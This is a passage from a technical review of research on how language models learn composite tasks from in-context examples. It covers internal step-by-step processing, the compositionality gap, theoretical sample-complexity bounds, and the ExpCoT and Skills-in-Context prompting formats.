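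The model learned familiar conversions more easily than random ones. On the dataset with many categories, it scored 96% when each category name was replaced with a synonym, 85% with an antonym and 60% with a random token. Li and colleagues then chained synonyms until the result looked arbitrary, so that "positive" became "tang". The model could still learn these conversions, but scores fell as the chains grew longer. Li and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the model was composing familiar steps. But the words also become less related as the chain grows, which could make them harder to associate even if the model wasn't composing steps.

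The hypothesis would explain why composite examples help so much in a mixed prompt. The model already knows how to give opposites and how to swap words, so a few composite examples could be enough to select the combination. The hypothesis is also more compatible with step alignment than the other mechanisms are, because it assumes that models can chain tasks. But if models also used simple-task examples to select the chain, those examples should help, or at least do no harm. The fall in accuracy is evidence against this stronger version of the hypothesis.

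Li and colleagues didn't test the stronger version, because their prompts for the longer task always showed examples of the whole task. Some prompts showed only the conversion and others showed classification with converted labels, but none combined the two. Adding conversions such as "positive" → "tang" to a prompt of reviews labelled "tang" would show whether a model can use examples of one step when no invented operators are involved.

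## Do models carry out a composite task step by step internally?

Models often carry out a composite task step by step internally, at least when every example in the prompt shows the whole task. In several small open models, the intermediate result becomes readable partway through the layers, before the final answer does. But models also reach some correct answers without any detectable intermediate result.

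Both findings come from prompts with no simple-task examples, so they don't show whether a model can use `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` as an example of the first step. The internal evidence from mixed prompts is more limited, consisting of two measurements of attention in one model, Mistral 7B.

### Attention in mixed prompts

Liu and colleagues compared attention outputs for simple and composite queries. The outputs looked alike on opposites and swap, but not on a task that the model performs well, which combines opposites with the past tense. From this contrast, they infer that a model has to distinguish the two kinds of query to reach high accuracy.

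This inference rests on two tasks that differ in more than accuracy. One reorders words and the other changes their form, and their prompts used different examples. Any of these differences could have changed the similarity scores without affecting how well the model recognises a composite query.

High similarity can also hide a distinction that lies along a single direction, and a small example shows how well. Suppose every output has a component of length 10 that all queries share, plus a component of length 1 that points one way for simple queries and the opposite way for composite ones. Two queries of different kinds then have a cosine similarity of

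$$\frac{10^2 - 1^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.98$$

while two of the same kind have a similarity of 1. Ordinary variation between words could easily hide that difference, but a later layer that reads only the small component could still separate the two kinds perfectly.

Information can be hard to find in real models for a similar reason. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested whether a digit from a question was present in the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A standard probe, a simple classifier trained on the states from many different prompts, identified the digit only 12 to 27% of the time, against 10% by chance. When Merin instead compared prompts that differed only in that digit, a probe identified it 79 to 88% of the time on average in three models and more often in a fourth, which shows that the state did contain the digit.

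Liu and colleagues also measured the average attention from a token in the query to a token in each group of examples, in layers 12, 15 and 18. The composite examples received more attention than the examples of either simple task, but all three averages were of roughly the same order of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues concede that this "alone does not rule out" clever use of the different groups, though they consider it unlikely given their other experiments. The caveat seems important, because a model that used the simple-task examples as steps would also have to attend to all three groups. Average attention can be the same whether one head attends to the `*` examples and another to the `#` examples, or every head attends to both.

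Per-token averages also hide the total attention each group receives. If a prompt has twenty simple-task examples and five composite ones, equal attention per token gives the simple-task examples about four times as much in total. Even the totals would not show how the model uses the information. To find that out, researchers have to change the information available to the model and see how its answer changes.

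### Evidence of steps in composite-only prompts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, made such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 15 two-step tasks. One was to give a word's opposite and then capitalise it, so `fast` becomes `slow` and then `Slow`. Each prompt contained five examples of the composite task, without intermediate results.

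The first method blocked the model's attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. The model can't learn the task if the block starts at the first layer, but a block that starts late enough changes nothing, because the model has already taken what it needs from the examples. When the block started in between, the models often gave an intermediate answer such as `slow`, and they switched to the full answer when it started a few layers later. This suggests that the model picks up "give the opposite" from the examples at an earlier layer than "capitalise", though it doesn't show when the model performs each operation.

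The second method tested whether the model's state carries each simple task in a reusable form, as a task vector does. Yang and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over 100 composite prompts. They then transplanted this average into prompts that contained only an input for one of the simple tasks and no examples. If $A_{\text{patch}}$ is the accuracy after the transplant at the best layer, $A_0$ the accuracy without it, and $A_{\text{ex}}$ the accuracy with five ordinary examples of the simple task, the strength of the effect is

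$$\text{strength} = \frac{A_{\text{patch}} - A_0}{A_{\text{ex}} - A_0}$$

A strength of 1 means the transplant works as well as the examples do. The table gives the strengths for five of the composite tasks.

| Composite task | Llama 3.1 8B, first step | Llama 3.1 8B, second step | Mistral 7B, first step | Mistral 7B, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
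| Country's capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Last item of a list, then its capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Last item of a list, then upper case | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

Yang and colleagues report an average strength of 0.66 across six selected tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 15 tasks, the average is 0.60 for that model and 0.48 for Mistral 7B, the model used in the attention tests. But in Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 15 tasks has one step with a strength of at least 0.88 and another with a strength below 0.5.

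The high strengths for the first steps are good evidence that the model processes the steps separately. If the transplanted state made the model perform the whole composite task, the model would turn `fast` into `Slow`, which is wrong when the task is only to give the opposite. A strength of 0.92 therefore means that, at some layer, the state carried "opposite" without "capitalise". The 0.24 for capitals is more ambiguous, because the state may have carried little about capitals or may have made the model give the opposite as well. Yang and colleagues suggest that a second step can be entangled with the result of the first.

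The strong results on the second step are less informative, because six of the tasks begin by selecting an item from a list, and the test of the second step supplies only one item. For example, if the task is to select the last item and name its capital city, a state that carried the whole task as a single operation would still produce the right capital, since the only item is also the last.

Yang and colleagues' third method, the logit lens, converts the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The intermediate answer ranked high in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This fits step-by-step processing, but in six of the 15 tasks the last step only changes a word's case. In those tasks, an intermediate answer such as `slow` could rank high partly because the model is producing the final answer, `Slow`.

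Together, the three methods provide fairly strong evidence that these models can process some composite tasks in stages. Yang and colleagues caution that they built their tasks from clearly different operations, such as recalling a fact and then changing its format, which makes the stages easier to tell apart.

### Knowing both steps but missing the answer

Even when a model can perform both steps, it often fails to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on questions that required two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models on tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task. In words, the gap is the share of wrong composite answers among the queries for which the model gets every step right:

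$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{queries with all steps and the composite right}}{\text{queries with all steps right}}$$

This measure avoids a problem with the scores on opposites and swap, where some failures came from weakness at giving opposites. The table shows the gap over four tasks with 100 queries each.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
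| OLMo 2: 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less as the models grew, and the gap did not shrink between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B version. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before they answered, so their improvement is not evidence of better internal composition.

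Part of the gap may also arise because models fail to identify the task. A model that sees book titles next to years has to infer that the years are their authors' birth years, and the separate steps make this more obvious. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction stating the task, the gap remained but fell more steeply as model size increased, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

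*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters knew almost every fact in 20 two-step chains but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This resembles answering `Poor Proud` to `* Rich Humble #`. In both cases, the model may have started the right sequence and stopped too early, or it may have performed only one task from the start.

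### Two routes to a correct answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also used the logit lens to see how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers. On some tasks, the intermediate value appeared clearly before the answer. For instance, when the model had to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite ranked high in the middle layers. They call this compositional processing. On other tasks, such as going from a film to its director's year of birth, they found no sign of the intermediate value, and they call this direct processing.

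The two routes were fairly distinct. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly the intermediate value appeared, 82% of the correct answers scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. But tasks with similar structures could leave different traces of the intermediate value. For example, adding 10 to a number and doubling the result differed from adding 100 and doubling.

Whether a model computes the intermediate value seems to depend on how it represents the inputs and answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well a single fixed shift could map the input's embedding to the direction that the network uses to output the answer. The better this worked for a task, the less the intermediate value appeared, and the fit of the shift accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how much it appeared. If one step is enough to get from input to answer, the model may not have to compute the intermediate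 value.

Compositional processing was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. The presence of an intermediate value accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, and the value often appeared when the answer was wrong. A model can therefore complete the first step and still fail, which fits the "Denmark" errors.

To test whether the intermediate value matters, Khandelwal and Pavlick took an internal state from a prompt for one word's opposite in German and inserted it into a prompt for a different word's opposite in Spanish. The score of the right answer fell by 0.95, so the main effect was disruption. But the score for the first word's opposite in Spanish rose by 0.20. That was not the answer to either prompt, so the inserted state must have contained the opposite itself, which later layers translated into Spanish. The effects were smaller for the tasks about products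 and companies.

However, a model does not necessarily use every value that can be read from its internal state. Merin showed this in Qwen2.5 7B with questions about the capital of the country in which a city lies. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, yet replacing the entire state at that token had no effect. The model was using the country at an earlier token. Replacing only the part of that earlier token's state that encoded the country changed the answer to match in 79 percentage points more cases than replacing a random part did. Yang and colleagues decoded intermediate answers only at the last token, so their decoding results are weaker evidence of step-by-step processing than their masking and transplant results.

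Merin's hidden digit shows that a model can carry information that standard tools miss. Some processing classed as "direct" may therefore involve an intermediate value that the logit lens can't translate into words.

Other studies of depth also have mixed results. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use more of their layers to combine results when a question involves more steps. It averaged over all answer tokens, which could obscure a difference at a single token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) restricted the test to single-token answers about family relationships and reached partly different conclusions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that in models trained specifically on chains of facts, successive layers look up the intermediate facts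 one after another. Transformers can therefore learn to work in steps, but ordinary pretraining doesn't always teach them to.

### Linking separate examples to steps

These results are consistent with the failures on mixed prompts. A prompt with only composite examples lets a model infer both operations from the same input-output pairs. A mixed prompt also requires step alignment, which means the model must match the `*` examples to one step and the `#` examples to the other.

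Masking could test for that connection. Blocking a model's attention to the `*` examples should lower its accuracy on composite queries if it uses them to learn the first step, and raise it if they only interfere. Liu and colleagues measured attention but did not block any, and Yang and colleagues had no simple-task examples to block.

The closest available test, from *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses invented word endings. Separate examples in the prompt show that "big" adds `-or`, "small" adds `-il`, "one" adds `-um` and "many" adds `-nak`. Three more examples combine size and number, such as "big one zud" → `zud-or-um`. The query asks for the missing combination, "big many wug". A model that combines the endings writes `wug-or-nak`, while one that copies the endings of the most similar example writes `wug-or-um`.

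Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the combined answer, six favoured the copy, and three were undecided. Size didn't determine the outcome, since Pythia 12B copied while Qwen3 1.7B combined. Blocking attention to the misleading `-um` had the larger effect in models that copied, while blocking attention to the word "many" in the query had the larger effect in models that combined. During training, raw attention weights tracked this difference less well than blocking did, which is another reason for caution about the averages from Mistral 7B.

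This is the best evidence that models can combine pieces shown separately, but it covers only composition by parts, since each property adds its own ending. A model could also get all the endings it needs from the three combined examples alone, so success doesn't prove that it used the separate examples.

The same experiments suggest that removing interference would not be enough. *From Copying to Composition* trained a small model further while penalising the heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the combined form. Similarly, a model that stopped matching `* Rich Humble #` to examples of the opposites task might not start combining opposites with swaps.

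Models seem to reuse some components for simple tasks in composite ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads whose output, converted into words, names the task, such as "opposite" for a prompt about opposites. They identified such heads for each step of several two-step tasks. Activating both sets recovered 12 to 50% of the performance on the composite task. But the signals for different tasks can also compete. In a prompt where the intended task was to name producers, one example paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, which could be either its producer or its country. After that example, the heads for naming producers tended to respond less and those for naming countries more. Extra `*` examples might weaken the signal for swapping in the same way.

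When the prompt supplies separate facts instead of examples, success depends heavily on the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year that could only be found by linking two sentences. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

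Larger models do far better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a separate table of facts for each step of a question and required an immediate answer. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, the model chained two or three tables perfectly and four with more than 75% accuracy. So a capable model can link the steps without writing out intermediate results. But these questions spelled out each step, and the tables contained every intermediate result, so the model only had to match strings. With `*` and `#`, a model has to infer the operations from examples and apply them to words that no example contains.

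## Does labelling the steps let models use the simple-task examples?

If models fail on mixed prompts because they don't connect each simple-task example with a step of the composite task, showing them the steps should help. Liu and colleagues tried adding intermediate results to the composite examples, naming the task that each example demonstrates, and writing every example as numbered steps. Each change raised accuracy in at least some models, but most models benefited from extra simple-task examples only when every example was written as numbered steps.

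### Adding the intermediate results

A chain-of-thought example shows the intermediate results as well as the answer, so `* Eager Proud #` → `Humble Listless` becomes `* Eager Proud #` → `Listless Humble #` → `Humble Listless`. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the composite examples this way and left the simple-task examples unchanged. They call this method naive chain-of-thought.

This format removes much of the difficulty of composition, because a model that follows it writes down the intermediate result instead of keeping it in its residual stream. Given `* Rich Humble #`, the model writes `Poor Proud #` and then only has to swap the two words, which up to 30 examples in the prompt demonstrate. Accuracy still fell as the number of simple-task examples grew, so keeping track of the intermediate result internally can't be the whole problem.

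Liu and colleagues give one example of the errors. For the query `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #` but then answered `Respect Grow` instead of `Disrespect Shrink`. They conclude that it applied both operations at the second step, where it should only have swapped. But the model would also have written `Respect Grow` if it had swapped the words in the original query, which would be ordinary task matching. Changing the intermediate result to `Wet Stand #` could separate the two explanations. A model that applies both operations to it would then answer `Lie Dry`, while one that swaps the words in the query would still answer `Respect Grow`.

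With 30 examples of each simple task and two composite ones, naive chain-of-thought raised average accuracy in seven of the twelve models and lowered it in five. Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 77.2% to 92.2%, and the larger DeepSeek model's from 71.3% to 85.9%. The biggest loss was 5.0 points, in Llama 13B, and all three Llama 2 models lost 3 to 4 points. Since each average has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, losses of that size could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues title these results "Chain-of-Thought examples may not help", which is fair for the older models but understates the gains in the newer 70B ones.

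*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports a similar problem in other tasks, finding that chain-of-thought consistently does worse than direct answering when a model has to infer a pattern from examples. The paper attributes this to models being poor at inferring the pattern explicitly and to the written reasoning putting more text between the examples and the answer. Neither reason fits the tasks with operators well, because the added working is one short line and the model never has to state a rule. But a written intermediate result can still contain a mistake, which the model then builds on.

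### Naming each example's task

Liu and colleagues also tagged the query and every example as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite". They tested nine models with five composite examples in the prompt. Averaged over all values of $k$, accuracy rose in every model, from a gain of 0.1 points (Llama 2 13B) to one of 11.4 points (Llama 7B). They describe the gains as 1 to 5 percent, but four of the nine fall outside that range. Extra simple-task examples still lowered accuracy.

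This result counts against the idea that models fail only because they don't recognise a composite query. The tag marks the query as composite, and five examples carry the same tag. A model that relied on the tags could ignore every simple-task example, and its accuracy would stay level. Changing the operators kept accuracy roughly level, so the models apparently give a shared tag less weight than a shared operator.

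Tags might fail because a word like "simple1" gives little information about the step. Tan's undergraduate thesis, *Examining Compositional Behavior in Large Language Models* (2024), gave every example an instruction in plain English. One composite task was to put one list of words in capitals, remove the first word of a second list, and join the two. The instruction listed these operations in order, and the prompt contained one worked example of the whole task. Adding an example of a single operation, such as putting a list in capitals, did not consistently improve any of the Flan-T5 or Llama 2-Chat models. Adding an example of an irrelevant task also sometimes raised accuracy.

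Tan's prompts contained only one example of a single operation, and it could add little because the instructions already explained what to do. Still, the prompts identified the task of every example and the order of the operations, and the extra example did not reliably help.

### What aligned examples are worth in theory

Liu and colleagues support their diagnosis with a mathematical analysis of how many examples a learner needs. The analysis is about whether a good learning rule exists and doesn't establish whether a transformer follows it.

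Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of candidate functions, such as "take opposites" or "swap". A composite task applies $T$ of them in sequence, so there are $|\mathcal{H}|^T$ possible composites. Proposition 1 covers a learner that sees only the inputs and final answers of $k_c$ composite examples. If it picks any composite that fits them all, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error} \leq \frac{1}{k_c}\left(T \ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

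A composite that is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits all the examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^{k_c}$, and the bound sums this probability over every possible composite. The number of composites grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows linearly with $T$.

With 100 candidate functions and two steps, there are 10,000 composites. For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the error bound is $12.2/k_c$, so the learner needs 245 examples to guarantee an error of at most 5%. With ten composite examples, the most that any prompt in the experiments contained, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

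Theorem 1 gives the learner more information. The composite examples now show their intermediate results, and the learner knows which step each simple-task example demonstrates. It can therefore learn each step separately, choosing among 100 functions each time. The theorem also assumes that any two candidates disagree on more than a share $\epsilon_0$ of inputs. If $k_t$ is the number of simple-task examples for step $t$, the learner identifies the whole composite task exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that for every step either $k_c$ or $k_t$ is at least

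$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{T\,|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

The appendix restates the theorem with $2/\epsilon_0$ in place of $1/\epsilon_0$, but the proof there gives $1/\epsilon_0$, so the 2 is probably an error. The table uses $1/\epsilon_0$, with 100 candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.05$.

| Steps | Composite examples needed, final answers only | Aligned examples needed for each step | Simple-task examples needed in total, if there are no composite ones |
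|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 245 | 166 | 332 |
| 4 | 429 | 180 | 720 |
| 10 | 981 | 199 | 1,990 |

The number of examples needed for each step grows only logarithmically with $T$, the improvement that Liu and colleagues emphasise. But a learner that relies on simple-task examples needs that many for every step, so the total grows slightly faster than linearly. The saving comes from reusing examples of one simple task for every composite task that contains it.

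The choice between $k_c$ and $k_t$ in the condition also limits what the theorem shows. Enough chain-of-thought composite examples make the simple-task ones unnecessary, so the theorem proves that simple-task examples can replace composite ones, but not that the two kinds add up. According to a remark in the appendix, they do add up if the simple-task inputs have the same distribution as the inputs to the corresponding step in the composite examples. This is plausible for swaps, because `Sad Less #` looks like `Poor Proud #`, but it isn't true of opposites, because `* Dry Lie` lacks the final `#` of `* Rich Humble #`. A learner can't tell from `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand` alone whether the first step should keep a `#` or delete it.

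The theory predicts only a small advantage for the tasks Liu and colleagues tested. Operations like swapping and capitalising give different outputs for nearly every input, so $\epsilon_0$ could be about 0.9. A two-step task would then need ten aligned examples for each step. If the composites also differed from one another this often, then by the argument behind Proposition 1, the task would need 14 examples with only final answers.

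### Do the steps need labels?

Two earlier theories partly inspired this analysis. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on roughly $D$ tasks can in principle be enough for all $D^T$ tasks built from $D$ operations in $T$ steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that if each step can use a different function, the number of examples must in general grow linearly with $T$, even when the examples show every step. This result shows how much Theorem 1 depends on its assumptions.

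Theorem 1 avoids this by assuming that any two candidates differ noticeably. Without that assumption, a learner could be slightly wrong at each step, and each step would need to be more accurate as the number of steps grew to keep the total error low.

The prospects are better if the same function applies at every step, as when a language model uses the same weights to produce each token. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that the number of examples needed then does not have to grow with $T$, provided the examples show the steps. If the examples show only final answers, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieve the best possible rate for two-symbol alphabets by training several predictors on random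 resamples of the examples and taking a majority vote for each token. Longer chains require more predictors but no more examples.

A single repeated function can also describe the tasks with operators. The rule "carry out the next operator and delete it" turns `* Rich Humble #` into `Poor Proud #` and then into `Proud Poor`, and it fits every simple-task example. A learner that considered this rule could use `* Dry Lie` and `Sad Less #` without knowing which step each belongs to, so labelling the steps is not the only way to make the examples useful.

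Proposition 2 is the part of the analysis meant to show that a learner must tell the examples apart. It makes two assumptions about the learner. One is that exchanging the sets of examples, so that the opposites examples take the place of the composite ones, for instance, makes no difference to what it learns. The other, which Liu and colleagues call focusing, is that its expected error on the composite task is no higher than on any simple task. If the simple tasks disagree with one another on at least a share $\Delta$ of inputs, the proposition states that such a learner must sometimes have an error on the order of $\Delta$. The proof arrives at

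$$\text{error} \geq \frac{T-1}{T+1}\,\Delta$$

One line of this proof seems to lose a factor of one half. Let $L_t$ be the expected error on simple task $t$. The proof treats $T\sum_t L_t$ as equal to the sum of $L_i + L_j$ over all pairs of tasks, but

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(L_i + L_j) = 2T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

Correcting this halves the bound, from $\Delta/3$ to $\Delta/6$ for two steps. The error remains on the order of $\Delta$, so the proposition still holds.

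The two assumptions also give a bound more directly. If exchanging the sets makes no difference, the error on a task doesn't depend on where its examples appear. The proof applies the focusing assumption whichever task comes first, so no task's error can be higher than another's, and all the errors must be equal. Where two tasks disagree, one answer can't be right for both, so their errors add up to at least $\Delta$, and each is at least $\Delta/2$.

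This bound is stronger than the corrected one, but the proposition covers only learners that are equally bad at every task in the prompt. The tested models don't fit that description. Task matching could explain their accuracy only if one composite example counted as much as 15 or more simple-task examples, so these models don't treat the sets as interchangeable.

The proof also leaves out the operators and gives every task the same inputs, so one input has several right answers. In a mixed prompt, `*` and `#` make the inputs different. A learner could then pool all the examples without knowing which set each came from, and still get every task right by learning the rule about the next operator. Proposition 2 therefore gives only weak support for the claim that models fail because they can't distinguish the sets.

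### Expanded chain-of-thought

The remedy that follows from Theorem 1 is to show the model where each simple-task example belongs. Expanded chain-of-thought (ExpCoT) treats a simple-task example as a composite example with parts missing. A task with $T$ operations has $T+1$ numbered positions, one for the input and one for the result of each operation. An example of the $t$-th simple task fills positions $t$ and $t+1$, and every other position gets the marker `???`. For opposites and swap, the examples become:

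| Example | Step1 | Step2 | Step3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | `* Eager Proud #` | `Listless Humble #` | `Humble Listless` |
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | `Wet Stand` | `???` |
| Swap | `???` | `Sad Less #` | `Less Sad` |

Once a model has written `Poor Proud #` at Step2, only the swap and composite examples show what to write at Step3. The opposites examples have just `???` there, so they no longer suggest taking opposites again.

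The next table compares the formats in the same prompts as before, with 30 examples of each simple task and two composite examples. The figures are percentages averaged over the nine tasks.

| Model | Final answers only | Naive chain-of-thought | ExpCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 30B | 67.6 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
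| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |

ExpCoT worked best for ten of the twelve models. The exceptions were Llama 2 7B, which did slightly better with final answers alone, and Llama 3.3 70B, for which naive chain-of-thought was about as good. On average, ExpCoT scored 9.9 points higher than final answers alone. Some of that gain comes from the intermediate results, which naive chain-of-thought also supplies. ExpCoT's average gain over naive chain-of-thought was 6.7 points.

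The two models that gained most from naive chain-of-thought, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 70B, gained little or nothing more from the numbered steps. Perhaps they could already align most of the examples once they saw the intermediate results, but their accuracies of around 90% also left less room for improvement.

How accuracy changes as simple-task examples are added is better evidence of whether models use them than average accuracy is. Adding more of these examples had previously lowered accuracy in most models, but with ExpCoT it raised accuracy. Accuracy still declined slightly only in some smaller models. Liu and colleagues suggest that those models can't identify the skills from the examples.

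*Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier theory of how step labels could have this effect. It studies transformers that learn a small neural network from examples of its inputs, intermediate values and outputs. It proves that a transformer can use attention to filter out everything in the prompt except the values for the current step, learn that step from what remains, then move on to the next. The construction attaches identifiers for the network's layers to the prompt, much as ExpCoT writes step numbers. Filtering also reduces the number of examples needed. For a network with ten inputs and ten hidden units, the number falls from on the order of 100 without intermediate values to on the order of ten with them. But all the examples in the paper show every step, so the theory doesn't cover incomplete ones like `* Dry Lie` → `Wet Stand`.

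The experiments also don't show which part of ExpCoT is responsible for the improvement. ExpCoT changes the simple-task examples in two ways, by numbering their steps and by adding `???` for the missing ones, and Liu and colleagues didn't test these separately. Each extra example also repeats the three-step format, so accuracy could rise partly because the model learns the format better. Giving some prompts the wrong step numbers, with swaps at the first step and opposites at the second, would help to separate these explanations, because if accuracy still rose with more examples, matching the examples to the right steps would not be the reason.

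Two other comparisons are missing. Every prompt had at least two examples of each simple task, so the results don't show whether including labelled simple-task examples works better than including none. Liu and colleagues also left out prompts without composite examples because they considered it meaningless to apply ExpCoT to them. But such prompts would be the most demanding test. The opposites examples run from Step1 to Step2 and the swap examples from Step2 to Step3, so together they imply the whole sequence, and by Theorem 1 a suitable learner needs only these examples.

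### What the labels give away

To write an ExpCoT prompt, someone has to know how many operations the task has, which comes first, and which examples demonstrate each one. A model given an ordinary mixed prompt would have to work out most of this itself. The labels even specify the order of the two operations, which the examples do not determine. So the success of ExpCoT shows that models can use the simple-task examples, but not that they can find the compositional structure by themselves.

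Despite this objection, ExpCoT still tests the diagnosis. If the models couldn't learn the operations from the examples, or couldn't apply one operation to the result of another, labels would do little good. Labels do help, which suggests that the models had both abilities and that alignment was at least part of what was missing. Liu and colleagues present ExpCoT as a proof of concept, and the results don't support much more than that.

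Giving a model the decomposition isn't always enough, either. In one experiment, *When Skills Fail to Compose* supplied skills as small blocks of learned parameters and specified which skills to use and in what order. Skills that worked alone and over two separate calls to the model still failed when combined in a single call. This is a different way to supply a skill, so the result doesn't contradict the ExpCoT results, but it means that knowing the steps and being able to combine them are separate requirements.

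### Skills tied to composite examples

Chen and colleagues had already found a format in which basic skills and composite examples help when combined. A Skills-in-Context prompt lists named skills, each with a short description and an example, and then gives a few composite examples, usually two. Each line of working in the composite examples names the skill it uses. For instance, the working for joining the last letters of several words includes a line that begins `Using the Skill <last letter>`. The skill's name serves the same purpose as a step number in ExpCoT, and also indicates what the skill is for.

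The table shows percent accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought and then with Skills-in-Context. The prompt's examples used two- or three-digit numbers.

| Task | Llama 65B | text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 7-digit numbers | 0 → 22 | 38 → 98.5 | 80 → 100 |
| Multiplying 5-digit numbers | 0 → 8 | 0 → 36 | 2 → 48.5 |

In an ablation, naming the skills in the working improved accuracy more than listing them in the prompt. The task was to choose numbers from a list of eight so that no two were neighbours and their sum was as high as possible. Chain-of-thought scored 72% and the full Skills-in-Context prompt 98%. Removing the list of skills lowered accuracy to 94%, while removing only the skill names from the working lowered it to 82%. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to ChatGPT, but the ablation may have used GPT-4. The chain-of-thought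 and full-prompt scores match GPT-4's elsewhere in the paper, where ChatGPT scores 55.5% and 92%.

Whichever model was used, linking skills to steps mattered more than describing the skills. When the working named the skills, adding the list of descriptions raised accuracy by only four points. Without those links, the list still did no harm, since accuracy was 82%, higher than with plain chain-of-thought. Mixed prompts lowered accuracy, and the list may have avoided this because a named skill with a description doesn't look like a finished answer to the query. The list was also short, whereas the mixed prompts contained up to 60 simple-task examples.

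The two studies test different kinds of generalisation. Chen and colleagues' composite examples already show the whole procedure on short inputs, and the queries mostly require more repetitions of it. As with ExpCoT, the models don't have to discover that two operations go together. Models can still combine skills incorrectly when problems vary more. This was one of the main causes of error in a sample of 50 of ChatGPT's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

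A model can do some of the preparation itself. When ChatGPT wrote the list of skills for joining last letters, the resulting prompt scored 100% on lists of 12 words, compared with 72.5% for chain-of-thought. But a person still reviews the list and then writes the composite examples that refer to it, so the model doesn't supply the links that mattered most in the ablation.

Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary text already contains some links of this kind, such as "by the Pythagorean Theorem", and suggest that models could add more to their own training data. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems and name the skill used at each step, then training Llama 2 models on the solutions. On harder competition problems, these models did better than models trained on GPT-4's ordinary chain-of-thought solutions. But GPT-4 was labelling its own working,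 with prompts that showed it how. It is harder to label examples that don't show where they fit in a larger task. In a talk on their study, Liu and colleagues listed step alignment for practical data among their open questions.

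## Do newer models and other ways of supplying skills avoid the failure?

It is not known whether the strongest current models also lose accuracy when a prompt contains more simple-task examples. Liu and colleagues tested twelve open models but lacked the resources to test the most powerful systems of the time, such as GPT-5. No known study has repeated their experiment on models from 2026. The smaller compositionality gap of o4-mini doesn't answer the question, because that test used no mixed prompts and let the model write out its working.

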